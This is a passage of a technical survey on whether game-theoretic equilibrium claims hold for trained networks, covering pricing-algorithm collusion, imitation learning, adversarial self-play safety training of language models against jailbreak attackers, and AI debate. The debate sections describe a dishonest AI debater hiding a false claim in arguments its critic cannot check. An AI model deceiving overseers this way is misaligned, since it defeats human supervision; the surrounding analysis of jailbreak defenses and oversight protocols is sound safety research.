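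A network trained to imitate the average of past play would lose the correlations between players. One method therefore keeps the past networks and draws one of them to play all the opponents in a given training position. This preserves the correlations during training, but agents that different people deploy separately have no such shared draw.

To measure exploitability, Anthony and colleagues put one exploiter in a game with six copies of a trained policy. On each turn, the exploiter samples a small set of possible moves, tries them against sampled moves by the opponents, and uses a value network to judge the resulting positions. It improves its play only one turn at a time and considers very few of the $10^{21}$ to $10^{64}$ legal combinations of moves. Its winnings are therefore only a lower bound on those of a best response.

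Seven copies of the same policy would each win a seventh of the games, or about 14%. The strongest exploiters won 48%, so the gain from deviating is at least 34 percentage points, and the six remaining copies win under 9% each on average. Further training reduced the winnings of a weaker exploiter that had only a few samples of the policy's play and didn't use its value network, but it hardly changed the strongest exploiter's result. The policies therefore became harder to exploit quickly, but there is no sign that the underlying weakness shrank.

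These tests cover one deviating player at a time. Two exploiters working together might win far more at the expense of the other five, and a small gain for a single exploiter wouldn't rule that out.

The matches between trained agents also show how much a policy's payoff depends on the other players. The strongest method overall won 22% of its games against six agents from a weaker method, which won only 4.5% in the reverse match. But against six copies of an older network that imitated human players, the weaker method won 26% and the stronger one 19%. Diplomacy has no equivalent of the value of a two-player zero-sum game, with which one can compare every policy.

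### Cooperation that depends on punishment

Players who meet repeatedly, with no known last round, can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who defects. With a known last round, cooperation needs something else, such as the memory limits discussed earlier. For example, each player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma might get 3 per round while both cooperate. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 that round, and a player being punished gets 1 per round. Each round counts for $\delta$ times as much as the round before.

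Suppose a defection triggers lasting punishment with probability $p$, and otherwise both players go back to cooperating. The defector gains 2 immediately and, with probability $p$, loses 2 in every later round. Defecting fails to pay if

$$2\le 2p(\delta+\delta^2+\cdots)=\frac{2p\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

At $\delta=0.9$, $p$ must be at least 1/9. Even a rather unreliable threat is enough.

Function approximation threatens cooperation that depends on punishing defectors. As two learners settle into cooperation and explore less, they rarely defect, so they get little practice at punishing. In a table, the entries for the situations that follow a defection stay close to their starting values. A network generalises to them from the situations it has seen, where cooperating almost always worked well, so it may keep cooperating with a defector. Its payoff in training wouldn't reveal the missing punishment,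 because neither player defects.

The threshold of 1/9 is also too low for a frozen network. It assumes that each defection has an independent chance of being punished, but a deterministic network either always punishes a given defection or never does. If it never does, a player who discovers this can defect in every round and earn a total of $5/(1-0.9)=50$, against 30 for cooperating throughout. If the network does punish, the defector earns $5+9=14$. Let $p$ now be the probability that the network learned to punish. Trying a defection earns $14p+50(1-p)$ on average, which exceeds 30 unless $p$ is at least 5/9.

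A learned punishment may also deter a single defection without deterring a longer plan. Suppose player 2 answers a defection with one round of defection and then cooperates again, whatever player 1 did in that round. Suppose also that player 1's trained policy returns to cooperating immediately, and that cooperating with a defector earns a payoff of 0. If a researcher forces player 1 to defect once, player 1 receives 5, 0, 3, 3 and so on, which is worth 0.7 less than cooperating throughout. But if player 1 defects in every round, it receives 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, which is worth about 31.05, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout.

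### What pricing algorithms learned

Economists have studied learned punishment mostly in markets where algorithms set prices. In these markets, keeping prices high counts as cooperation and undercutting a rival counts as defection. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) explains that high prices can be a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if sellers threaten to punish anyone who undercuts them, and that algorithms can learn such strategies.

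In the best-known experiment, from 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues let two tabular Q-learning algorithms compete in a simulated market. Each chose one of 15 prices after seeing both firms' previous prices, so there were 225 possible situations. Profits ended up about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

To test whether the learned prices were mutual best responses, Calvano and colleagues held each firm's final policy fixed, calculated the other firm's optimal reply and compared it with what that firm had learned. At the prices the pair reached, both firms were playing best responses in about half of the sessions, and the average loss from suboptimal play was 0.2%. They also forced one firm to undercut for a single period. The rival lowered its price as well, and both then gradually returned to the old prices. Undercutting was unprofitable in more than 95%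 of cases. They interpreted the rival's response as learned punishment.

Prices may also stay high simply because neither algorithm has found a profitable deviation. Abada and Lambin (2020) studied algorithms that operate batteries and argued that apparent collusion could come from imperfect exploration. In *Collusion by mistake*, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) add evidence that more thorough exploration changes the outcome, and suggest that more sophisticated algorithms might compete harder.

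In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) found evidence for this explanation. They trained 1,024 pairs of pricing algorithms in the market used by Calvano and colleagues, froze the policies and computed an exact best response to each. Undercutting for one period was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, much as in the original experiment. But switching to the best long-run plan raised a firm's discounted profit by 17.5% on average, and at least one firm had a profitable deviation in all but one of the pairs.

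The two sets of results are hard to reconcile. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the 0.2% loss measures the gain from changing one decision, at the prices the pair reached, and then returning to the learned policy. Both figures could then be right, just as constant defection helped the defector in the prisoner's dilemma above but a single defection didn't. But Calvano and colleagues describe their calculation as a comparison with best responses, and they concluded that even a smart opponent could gain very little. Differences in training explain some of the discrepancy. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the average gain from a best response fell to 10.4%. Five pairs is a small sample, but 10.4% is still about fifty times 0.2%.

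Their other tests also cast doubt on whether the price cuts were punishments. When they forced a firm to raise its price to the monopoly level, its rival cut its own price in 94% of pairs, just as it did after an undercut. As they acknowledge, this test alone isn't conclusive, because a punishment rule may react to any departure from the agreed price. But they also matched the trained algorithms with a program that kept its price high until it was undercut, then charged the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the algorithms undercut it.

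The algorithms' coordination didn't carry over to new partners either. Within the original pairs, the average price was 67% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. It fell to 13% when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched algorithms from different pairs, with learning switched off. This resembles the mismatch between the two standards, although the original pairs weren't at an exact equilibrium.

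All of these algorithms used tables, so function approximation can't be the cause. The tables could hold a punishment rule, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed by writing two by hand. Training gave the algorithms too little experience of the relevant situations.

### Tests with neural networks

Most studies of algorithmic pricing still use tables, as *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) instead trained 100 pairs of neural networks in the same kind of market, with continuous prices. The method was soft actor-critic, in which one network sets prices while another estimates how profitable they are. After 50,000 periods, profits were about 30% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

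Frick then froze the networks and made one firm deviate for one period by charging the price that would earn the most against its rival's last price. The deviation was unprofitable in 36% of the tests and usually gained very little in the rest. Over all tests, the median gain was 0.003% and the mean was 0.06%.

Frick averages each gain over 100 periods, which makes these percentages look small. A mean of 0.06% corresponds to about 6% of one period's profit, and a firm that could repeat the deviation would gain more. Frick also extended the failed deviations to five consecutive periods, and 83% of them still failed. One-period changes to other prices did no better on average. Frick describes the cases that passed as mutual best responses, but it didn't compute an exact best response or search more widely, so the tests show only that a few simple deviations were unprofitable.

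The pass rate alone is also weak evidence of punishment, because a deviation can be unprofitable without it. At the competitive price, a firm gains nothing by changing its price even if its rival never reacts. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level, 41% of the deviations were unprofitable. Frick finds signs of punishment, however, in the sessions that passed at the end of training, where the rival cut its price for a period and both firms then gradually raised theirs.

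Frick also tried PPO, which gives the clearest case of missing punishment. Its profits rose more than 80% of the way to the monopoly level in about 5,000 periods, but it charged high prices whatever its rival did. A rival could therefore undercut the policy indefinitely, even though this was the more successful training run by profit.

Some tests only check whether the rival reacts to a deviation. *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) counts a case as evidence of cooperation if the rival lowers its price within five periods. But a reaction may be too mild to deter deviation. In the experiments of *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), the most successful pricing algorithms learned "win-stay, lose-shift", which keeps an action after a good result and changes it after a bad one. If two such players are cooperating in the prisoner's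 dilemma above and one defects, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. At $\delta=0.9$, the defector gains 2 and then loses only 1.8, so the punishment is easy to see but slightly too small to deter defection.

### Learning an equilibrium by imitation

The same difficulty arises when a network learns from recordings of expert players who are already at equilibrium, because experts who successfully deter defection never have to punish it. In the prisoner's dilemma, their recordings contain only cooperation, so a network that always cooperates reproduces them perfectly. A player who defects against that network in every round earns 50 instead of 30.

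In *Matching Multiple Experts*, Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) build on an earlier example by Tang and colleagues to prove a general result. Even if the imitators reach every situation and take every action exactly as often as the experts do, the gain from deviating can grow in proportion to $1/(1-\delta)$. Total payoffs grow at the same rate, so the gain can't be larger than this by more than a constant factor. However, exact imitation recovers the equilibrium if the experts visit every situation in the game. Matching only how often each situation occurs isn't enough, because different actions can lead to the same situations.

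Recordings therefore need to include what happens after deviations, even though players at equilibrium don't deviate. Earlier work on learning from recorded play required data on the equilibrium and on every deviation by a single player. Zhang and colleagues relax this requirement by letting a deviation that the data cover well replace a best response that the data cover badly, which adds the difference in payoff between the two to their error bound.

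In practice imitation is never exact, and the imitation error is a poor guide to exploitability. Bergerault and colleagues show that it is PPAD-hard (at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in general) to compute the smallest gain from deviating that is compatible with a given error, even when the game is fully known.

They do obtain a usable upper bound when each expert's policy is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is a best response whatever the other players do. Let ε be the largest imitation error of any player, measured as the average total difference between the imitator's and the expert's action probabilities in the situations that the experts visit. With $n$ players, the gain from deviating is then at most

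$$\frac{2n\varepsilon}{(1-\delta)^2}.$$

For two players with $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.9$, the bound is 4, while the largest possible gain is 20. At $\delta=0.99$ the bound is 400, which is useless because no gain can exceed 200. Bergerault and colleagues extend the bound to games in which a player's best response changes little when the others' policies change slightly, but using it requires working out how much the best response can change. Cooperation that depends on punishment doesn't meet the stricter condition, because the best reply to a player who always defects is to defect.

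## Do equilibrium arguments for safe language models hold for trained models?

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and other people look for prompts that get past this training. This contest resembles a two-player zero-sum game, so an equilibrium might protect a model against every prompt, including those nobody has tried. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into a theorem and a training method called Self-RedTeam. Researchers have made a similar argument for debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge and the rules are meant to make honesty the winning strategy.

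### The theorem behind Self-RedTeam

An attacker writes a prompt $x$ and a defender writes a reply $y$. A reward model, a network that grades replies, scores the pair between −1 and 1. Unsafe replies score −1 and safe ones score at least 0. The defender's objective is to maximize the score, and the attacker's is to minimize it. The defender can always refuse, which scores 0 because a refusal is safe but unhelpful.

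Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender replies safely to every prompt, as judged by the reward model. Suppose that at some equilibrium a prompt $x_0$ gets an unsafe reply. An attacker who sends only $x_0$ reduces the defender's payoff to −1. The attacker can't gain by switching to this strategy, so the defender's average payoff must already be −1. But then the defender could gain by refusing every prompt, so the profile isn't an equilibrium.

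In an appendix, Liu and colleagues say that the theorem describes a property of an equilibrium and is "not a guarantee of convergence to one". They add that it covers only the zero-sum part of the reward. In training, both players also earn reward for following a format, and the attacker also earns some for preserving the intent of the harmless or harmful "seed" prompt it rewrites. Liu and colleagues treat these extra rewards as constraints on the players' policies and claim that the theorem still applies within those constraints.

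The proof doesn't quite carry over, because the example constraints exclude the deviations it relies on. The defender must not refuse benign prompts, so it can't switch to refusing everything. The attacker must remain able to produce benign prompts, so it can't send one harmful prompt every time. One could repair the defender's half of the proof by assuming that some permitted policy refuses harmful prompts and answers benign ones safely. But that policy would have to tell harmful prompts from benign ones, which is much harder than always refusing.

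### What an approximate equilibrium would guarantee

The proof treats the defender's reply to each prompt as fixed, but language models usually sample their replies at random. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theorem then guarantees safety only on average. For example, suppose the attacker always sends a prompt to which the best reply is a refusal, and the defender refuses. On another prompt, which the attacker never sends, the defender would give an unsafe reply worth −1 half the time and an excellent reply worth 1 the other half. The average score on that prompt is 0, so the attacker gains nothing by switching to it. The defender gains nothing by improving its reply to a prompt that never arrives. The two strategies are therefore an exact Nash equilibrium, despite the unsafe replies to the second prompt.

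Liu and colleagues don't extend the theorem to approximate equilibria, but the same two deviations give a bound. (This calculation and the ones below are not theirs.) Suppose the attacker can gain at most $\varepsilon_A$ and the defender at most $\varepsilon_D$ by deviating. Let $u$ be the defender's current average score and $R(x)$ its average score on prompt $x$. Refusing everything would earn at least 0, so $u\ge-\varepsilon_D$. Sending only $x$ would gain the attacker $u-R(x)$, so

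$$R(x)\ \ge\ u-\varepsilon_A\ \ge\ -(\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_D).$$

If unsafe replies score −1, safe ones score $r$, and the defender replies unsafely with probability $p$, then $R(x)=(1-p)r-p$. Therefore

$$p\ \le\ \frac{r+\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_D}{1+r}.$$

| Score of a safe reply, $r$ | Largest unsafe probability at an exact equilibrium | Largest unsafe probability if $\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_D=0.02$ |
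|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 35% |
| 1 | 50% | 51% |

The reward for good answers weakens the guarantee far more than a small approximation error does. A designer could set the penalty for an unsafe reply at 100 times the reward for a good answer, as in the second row, but the approximation errors would then have to be small compared with that reward.

Researchers can use the first inequality without a theoretical bound on $\varepsilon_D$, because they can estimate $u$ by having the trained attacker and defender play each other. The difficulty is $\varepsilon_A$. A small $\varepsilon_A$ means that no prompt does much more damage than the attacker's current ones, which is nearly what the theorem was supposed to prove.

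The bound also assumes that the attacker can switch to sending $x_0$ every time. A trained attacker writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually spreads its probability over a huge number of prompts. Even if it gives each token of a 100-token prompt a probability of 0.9, the whole prompt has a probability of only about 0.00003. Suppose that attackers in the permitted class can replace at most a share $q$ of their usual prompts with $x_0$, and that the defender currently earns the value of the game, $V$. This deviation gains the attacker $q\,(V-R(x_0))$. If no attacker in the class can gain more than ε,

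$$R(x_0)\ \ge\ V-\frac{\varepsilon}{q}.$$

With $V=0$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $q=0.001$, the bound is −10, which rules out nothing because no reply scores below −1. The bound is more useful if the defender fails on many similar prompts, since $q$ can then be their combined share. But a user who has found $x_0$ can send it every time, and this user is outside the restricted class.

### How training differs from the game

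Self-RedTeam uses one network as both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role, and adds the two roles' training losses. Neither role can deviate alone, because any change to the weights can affect both. Suppose raising a weight would help the attacker exactly as much as lowering it would help the defender. The two updates cancel and training stops, although each role could gain if the weight affected only that role.

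Even when the attacker and defender share weights, the trained network defines two separate policies, so researchers can freeze the defender and train a new attacker against it. Sharing weights only removes a reason to think that training stops at an equilibrium. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) object to sharing weights more directly in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, arguing that a model that can write harmful attacks when suitably instructed is necessarily unsafe as a defender.

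Training also penalizes both roles for straying from the original model. For each token, the penalty is 0.01 times the logarithm of how much more likely the token has become. Take a 100-token prompt in which the original model gives each token a probability of 0.1. An attacker that always sends this prompt incurs a penalty of about 2.3, while the score can fall by at most 2. If its usual prompts carry little penalty, the attacker does better by sticking with them, even if this prompt works every time. Training therefore aims at an equilibrium of the game with the penalty included, but the penalty doesn't apply to real users.

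Finally, "safe" in the theorem means that the reward model's score isn't negative. In training, that score comes from WildGuard, a network that classifies prompts and replies. Training therefore rewards the defender as much for a harmful reply that WildGuard misses as for a safe one.

Even if every verdict is right, the reward formula can violate the theorem's premise that unsafe replies score below refusals. The defender gains or loses $h$ depending on whether its reply is harmless, and $f$ depending on whether it was right to refuse or answer. A harmful answer to a benign prompt therefore scores $f-h$, and refusing that prompt scores $h-f$. If $h$ and $f$ are equal, both replies score 0, so the premise requires $h$ to be larger than $f$.

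### What the benchmarks measured

Self-RedTeam made models safer against most of the attacks that Liu and colleagues tried. After this training, Qwen2.5-14B, an openly available model, gave harmful replies to 37% of the adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak, down from 74%. The success rate of an automated attack that adapts to the model over several turns fell from 76% to 66%. In the two tests of excessive refusal, the trained model complied with slightly more of the harmless prompts in one and slightly fewer in the other.

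These results also show that the trained policies were far from an equilibrium of the idealised game. The benchmark runs always took the most likely next token, so each prompt had a fixed reply. If the reward model also scores the reply to even one successful prompt as unsafe, then $R(x)=-1$ for that prompt, and the first inequality above implies that $\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_D$ is at least 1. Liu and colleagues point out that the defender's success rate in training settled near 100%, and suggest that training was approaching the safe region. But that rate measures success against the attacker the defender was trained with, which evidently missed many prompts that work.

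Wen et al. and Paulus et al. each tested released Self-RedTeam versions of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and used other models to grade the replies. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded before and after training.

| Evaluation by | WildGuardTest, adversarial prompts | WildJailbreak, adversarial prompts | Do Anything Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 30% → 18% | 86% → 49% | 39% → 22% |
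| Wen and colleagues | 37% → 26% | 70% → 44% | 33% → 32% |
| Paulus and colleagues | 39% → 22% | 70% → 41% | 36% → 36% |

All three evaluations found a clear improvement on the first two benchmarks, so WildGuard's errors alone don't explain it. Both outside evaluations found almost no improvement on the third. Differences in the grading, other test settings or the version of the trained model could explain this.

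### MAGIC asks for a best reply to every prompt

Wen and colleagues strengthen the theorem by using a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must reply as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Let $M$ be the score of the best available reply to a prompt. If the defender sometimes gave a reply that scored less, its average score would be below $M$, and it could improve by always giving the best reply. So every reply it gives with positive probability scores $M$. This is at least the score of a refusal, so every sampled reply is safe.

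The proof does not involve the attacker. In effect, it shows that if a safe reply is always available and unsafe replies score below 0, a defender that always gives a best reply never gives an unsafe one. The theorem is true, but its equilibrium condition is very demanding.

An approximate version gives a tighter bound than the one for Nash equilibrium. If the defender's average score on a prompt is within ε of $M$, and unsafe replies score −1, the probability of an unsafe reply is at most $\varepsilon/(1+M)$. With $\varepsilon=0.02$, that is at most 2%, whatever a good answer earns. This bound requires the defender to be within ε on every prompt. If it is only within ε on average over the training prompts, its score can fall short by as much as $\varepsilon/q$ on a prompt that makes up a share $q$ of them.

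A language model that samples its replies from a softmax cannot satisfy the exact theorem, because the softmax gives every unsafe reply a nonzero probability. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that computing an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium is generally intractable for language models. Their method, MAGIC, approximates one by training two separate networks in turn, each against a frozen copy of the other.

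MAGIC reduced the success rate of adversarial WildGuardTest prompts against Qwen2.5-7B from 37% to 2%. But the success rate of a stronger automated attack on another benchmark only fell from 75% to 55%, and in a multi-turn test that counted an attack as successful if any of ten attempts worked, the rate fell from 95% to 85%. Wen and colleagues compared attackers and defenders from different stages of training and concluded that the game gradually reached an equilibrium. The other tests suggest that training had only stopped producing better attacks.

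### AdvGame gives up the zero-sum game

Paulus and colleagues also train separate networks, but their method, AdvGame, uses a non-zero-sum reward. They argue that an attacker whose goal is the opposite of the defender's can win by making the defender write gibberish, which teaches the defender little about safety. Their attacker instead succeeds if the defender answers a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. A judge compares pairs of replies rather than scoring each one separately.

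They argue that this game has a unique Nash equilibrium when the policies are tables and both players are penalized for moving away from their original models. With a table, the defender can choose its best reply to each prompt separately, and the penalty makes that choice unique. The same reasoning applies to the attacker once the defender's replies are fixed. A network uses the same weights to reply to every prompt, so its best compromise depends on which prompts the attacker sends most often.

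The defender's best reply in the argument also relies on knowing the seed behind each prompt. A defender that sees only the prompt may have to guess whether the intent is harmful, and the best guess again depends on the attacker's strategy.

Paulus and colleagues don't claim that every reply is safe at this equilibrium, and the penalty would prevent that from being true. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies the original odds of an unsafe reply by $e^{-g/\beta}$, where $g$ is how much less the unsafe reply earns and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With their $\beta$ of 0.1 and $g=1$, odds of 1 to 1 fall to about 1 to 22,000. That would be a large improvement, but someone who can send a prompt repeatedly may still get an unsafe reply.

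AdvGame reduced the success rate of HarmBench's precomputed attacks on Qwen2.5-7B from 32% to 5%. Two adaptive attacks in natural language succeeded 7% and 10% of the time. A third, which isn't limited to readable text, succeeded 25% of the time, slightly more often than against Self-RedTeam. AdvGame's own attacker still succeeded on 11% of the test cases when it had ten attempts at each. Paulus and colleagues designed the defence for natural-language attacks, so a claim about its robustness should specify that class.

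The experiments give mixed evidence on whether the game itself produces the safety gains. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-14B, 37% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded after self-play, compared with 51% after training on fixed attacks. Paulus and colleagues found attack success rates of 9% with a learning attacker and 17% with one that had learned only the output format. But the rate rose to 31% when their judge scored replies one at a time, and to 50% when they stopped using a running average of the weights to generate training examples. For MAGIC, freezing the attacker lowered the rate from 20% to 13%, although the defender then refused more harmless requests. An evolving opponent can help, but these gains don't show that training reached an equilibrium.

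### What debate was meant to guarantee

In debate, one AI system defends an answer and another looks for flaws in it. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 to let people supervise work they couldn't check themselves. Suppose an argument has about a million steps. The critic picks the half that contains a mistake, then the faulty half of that half, and after 20 rounds the human judge has only one step to check. If the critic always finds the half with the mistake, a false argument loses.

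With optimal play, debate lets a judge with limited time decide surprisingly hard questions. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, but the paper argues that the theory should focus on what the debaters can learn.

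Beth Barnes described in 2020 how the guarantee fails for debaters with limited computing power. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims that a product of two huge primes is itself prime. It divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The critic can quickly test that the number isn't prime, but would have to factor it to choose the right range. If there are $10^{100}$ possible factors and each round halves the range, the critic has to guess correctly about 332 times in a row.

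A critic with unlimited time would win, so lying isn't part of a Nash equilibrium. But if factoring is as hard as people believe, no efficient critic has more than a negligible chance of winning. The lie can therefore survive in a computational equilibrium, which considers only efficient deviations. The difficulty of finding a winning deviation, which protected KataGo in Go, protects the liar here. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that such arguments also arose unplanned in Barnes's debate experiments.

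### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol in which the critic doesn't have to find the false subclaim. A prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The two continue with that subclaim, and a human judges the last one. The prover earns points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, with more points in later rounds.

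Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither player knows which. The estimator can give each a 10% probability of being false. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, the error falls to 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

The main theorem has two parts. Let $d$ be the depth of the debate and ρ a measure of how sensitive a conclusion is to mistakes in its subclaims. An honest prover can earn at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on most questions, whatever the estimator does. For every fixed prover there is also an estimator, needing not too much more computation than the prover, that limits the prover's average payoff to

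$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta.$$

A prover that answers only half the questions correctly can earn at most about half as much as an honest one. The estimator can reduce η by using more computation.

The first part requires the honest prover to know the answers to all the subclaims and to find a breakdown that isn't too sensitive. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρε. When a conclusion rests on a majority of studies and two thirds are in favour, ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 are in favour, one mistake overturns the result and ρ is 50. An honest prover may lose if every breakdown it can find is too sensitive, so the protocol can reject true claims. The second part doesn't need either condition, so the protocol still limits what a dishonest prover earns. An earlier version of the paper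 defined sensitivity in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of its authors later corrected it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues then show that a prover at equilibrium answers correctly with probability above $1-5\varepsilon$. They use a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a policy first and the estimator then chooses its best response. The theorem allows approximate equilibria only if their error is below $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$. For 95% accuracy with $\rho=4$ and payoffs between −1 and 1, the error must be below about 0.00004 at $d=3$ and about $2.4\times10^{-9}$ at $d=10$. The bound on the estimator's computation grows with the inverse square of that error, so at depth 10 it includes a factor of about $10^{17}$. Real debates may need much less computation, but the theorem would give no guarantee for a trained pair within 0.01 of equilibrium at either depth.

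Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the prover's average payoff indicates whether training succeeded. This works only if the estimator is close to its best response, because a prover can earn a high payoff with false answers if the trained estimator is weak. The guarantee also applies only to the average over a distribution of questions, so a prover could be wrong on every question of some rare type.

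### Making honesty a dominant strategy

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes several of these limitations. In its protocol, the prover breaks its claim into subclaims and states which are true. The critic can win by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims. Otherwise, the critic picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities it calculates from the prover's statements, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

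Suppose a conclusion holds only if a majority of studies support it, and a prover defends it falsely by claiming that two thirds do. At least a quarter of the studies the prover cites as favourable must then be misreported, so a critic that picks one of them at random finds a false subclaim at least a quarter of the time. In general, the critic's chance is at least $1/\rho$ per round, or $1/\rho^d$ over a debate of $d$ rounds. With $\rho=4$ and $d=3$ that is 1 in 64, so about 300 independent debates give a 99% chance of exposing a false claim.

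This holds for each question, not just on average, and whatever the other player does. Li and colleagues therefore call honesty a dominant strategy for both players, and argue that dominant strategies are much easier to train for than a Stackelberg equilibrium. That is plausible, because a player's best policy doesn't change when the opponent's policy does. They also prove that no protocol that learns about human judgement only by asking questions can work with substantially fewer queries.

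Debate can fall short as a safety measure even when both players are honest. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that honest debaters may reveal information in the transcript that they shouldn't. It also notes that safety cases based on debate need further assumptions about training and deployment to infer honesty from success in a debate.

However, Li and colleagues' protocol may avoid the main problem with function approximation when it comes to catching false claims. The critic's probabilities come from a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, so a designer could apparently write the critic as ordinary code instead of training a network. Protection against false claims would then not depend on training finding a best response, though it would still depend on correct human judgements at the end, a sound rule for combining the subclaims and enough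 repetitions. The prover would still have to learn to break true claims into subclaims that it can defend.

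## How should authors word a convergence claim?

The theorems behind Self-RedTeam and debate describe equilibria, but people use the networks that training produces. A paper that reports "convergence to a Nash equilibrium" could be describing the theoretical result or the trained networks, so its wording has to make clear what the researchers proved, computed or tested.

The table gives example sentences for an imaginary pair of network policies in a two-player zero-sum game with payoffs from −1 to 1. The rows are ordered from the strongest evidence about the trained networks to the weakest.

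| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Exact best responses to the trained policies | "Neither player can gain more than 0.05 by deviating." | "The policies are a Nash equilibrium." |
| A certified upper bound | "We proved that neither player can gain more than 0.08 by deviating." | "The largest gain from deviating is 0.08." |
| A stated search for deviations | "The best of ten PPO exploiters, each trained for 20 million steps, gained 0.03 in fresh games." | "No opponent can gain more than 0.03." |
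| Matches against a fixed set of opponents | "The policy beat eight earlier programs over 1,000 games each." | "Exploiters gain nothing against the policy." |
| A theorem about an idealised algorithm | "With a table and exact updates, the algorithm converges to a Nash equilibrium. We trained a network on sampled games." | "Our network converges to a Nash equilibrium." |

Each sentence on the right uses wording that would need stronger evidence. A full gap of 0.05 is small, but the gap at a Nash equilibrium is 0. A certified limit of 0.08 may be loose, so perhaps no deviation gains that much. A search that finds a gain of 0.03 sets no upper limit, because it may have missed a larger gain. In the auction networks of Curry and colleagues, gradient ascent found as little as 53% of the largest gain.

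Matches against a fixed set of opponents are even weaker evidence, because those opponents didn't train to beat the policy. Ding, Su and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies*, describe an agent that learned through self-play to hide in a corner in the Atari game Boxing. They think this isn't a bad policy against average opponents, who may never find the agent. But an exploiter trained against the agent learned to reach the corner and beat the agent heavily.

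A theorem about an idealised algorithm may be a good reason to try that algorithm with a network, but it does not bound the network's gap.

### What Nash-DQN's exploiters found

Ding and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-DQN, uses a network to estimate a small table of payoffs, one for each pair of actions in the current state. A standard solver finds an equilibrium of that table, and the players follow it. Training moves each estimate towards the immediate reward plus the discounted equilibrium value of the next state.

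In the abstract, they say they want to find equilibrium policies that are "free from exploitation by even the adversarial opponents". That fairly describes an exact equilibrium in a zero-sum game. They also call the policies their algorithms produce "robust to exploitation", which is a claim about trained networks.

Ding and colleagues' convergence theorem covers a version of the algorithm that uses tables and explores by being optimistic about actions it has rarely tried. Nash-DQN uses a network and explores by sometimes acting at random, so the theorem doesn't support their claim that the network's estimates will "eventually converge" to the equilibrium values. They state the theorem's restrictions clearly elsewhere, but omit them when they make this claim.

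The evidence about the networks comes from exploiters that Ding and colleagues trained from scratch for 10,000 games against each finished policy. They used six video games, all cut to 300 steps. The exploiters used DQN, a standard method that learns a value for each action. The table shows their highest smoothed scores.

| Game | Score against Nash-DQN | Lowest score against four earlier methods |
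|---|---|---|
| SlimeVolley | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Boxing | −74.57 | 27.63 |
| Double Dunk | −0.25 | 2.61 |
| Pong | −1.72 | 3.59 |
| Tennis | −0.35 | 2.87 |
| Surround | 1.03 | 1.32 |

In five of the six games, the exploiters did worse against Nash-DQN than against any of the earlier methods. This is good evidence that Nash-DQN is harder for this kind of exploiter to beat. The figures may not be typical, though, because the paper describes them in one place as results for the best models and in another as averages over all runs. A policy picked because exploiters did badly against it will look safer than a typical one.

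The negative scores show that the exploiters were weaker than a best response. These games treat both players alike, so an exploiter could score 0 on average by copying the policy it faces, and a best response scores at least that much. The Boxing exploiters were therefore at least 75 points short of a best response. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their exploiters are weaker than a best response, but they also take the negative scores as a sign that their agents are "extremely difficult to be exploited", though a weak exploiter would produce negative scores too. They label these scores "approximate exploitability (lower is better)" in their tables, so a method looks better when the exploiter it faces has learned badly.

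They also trained exploiters for five times as long in five of the games. The policies remained hard to exploit in four of them, but not in Double Dunk, where the shorter test had given a score of −0.25.

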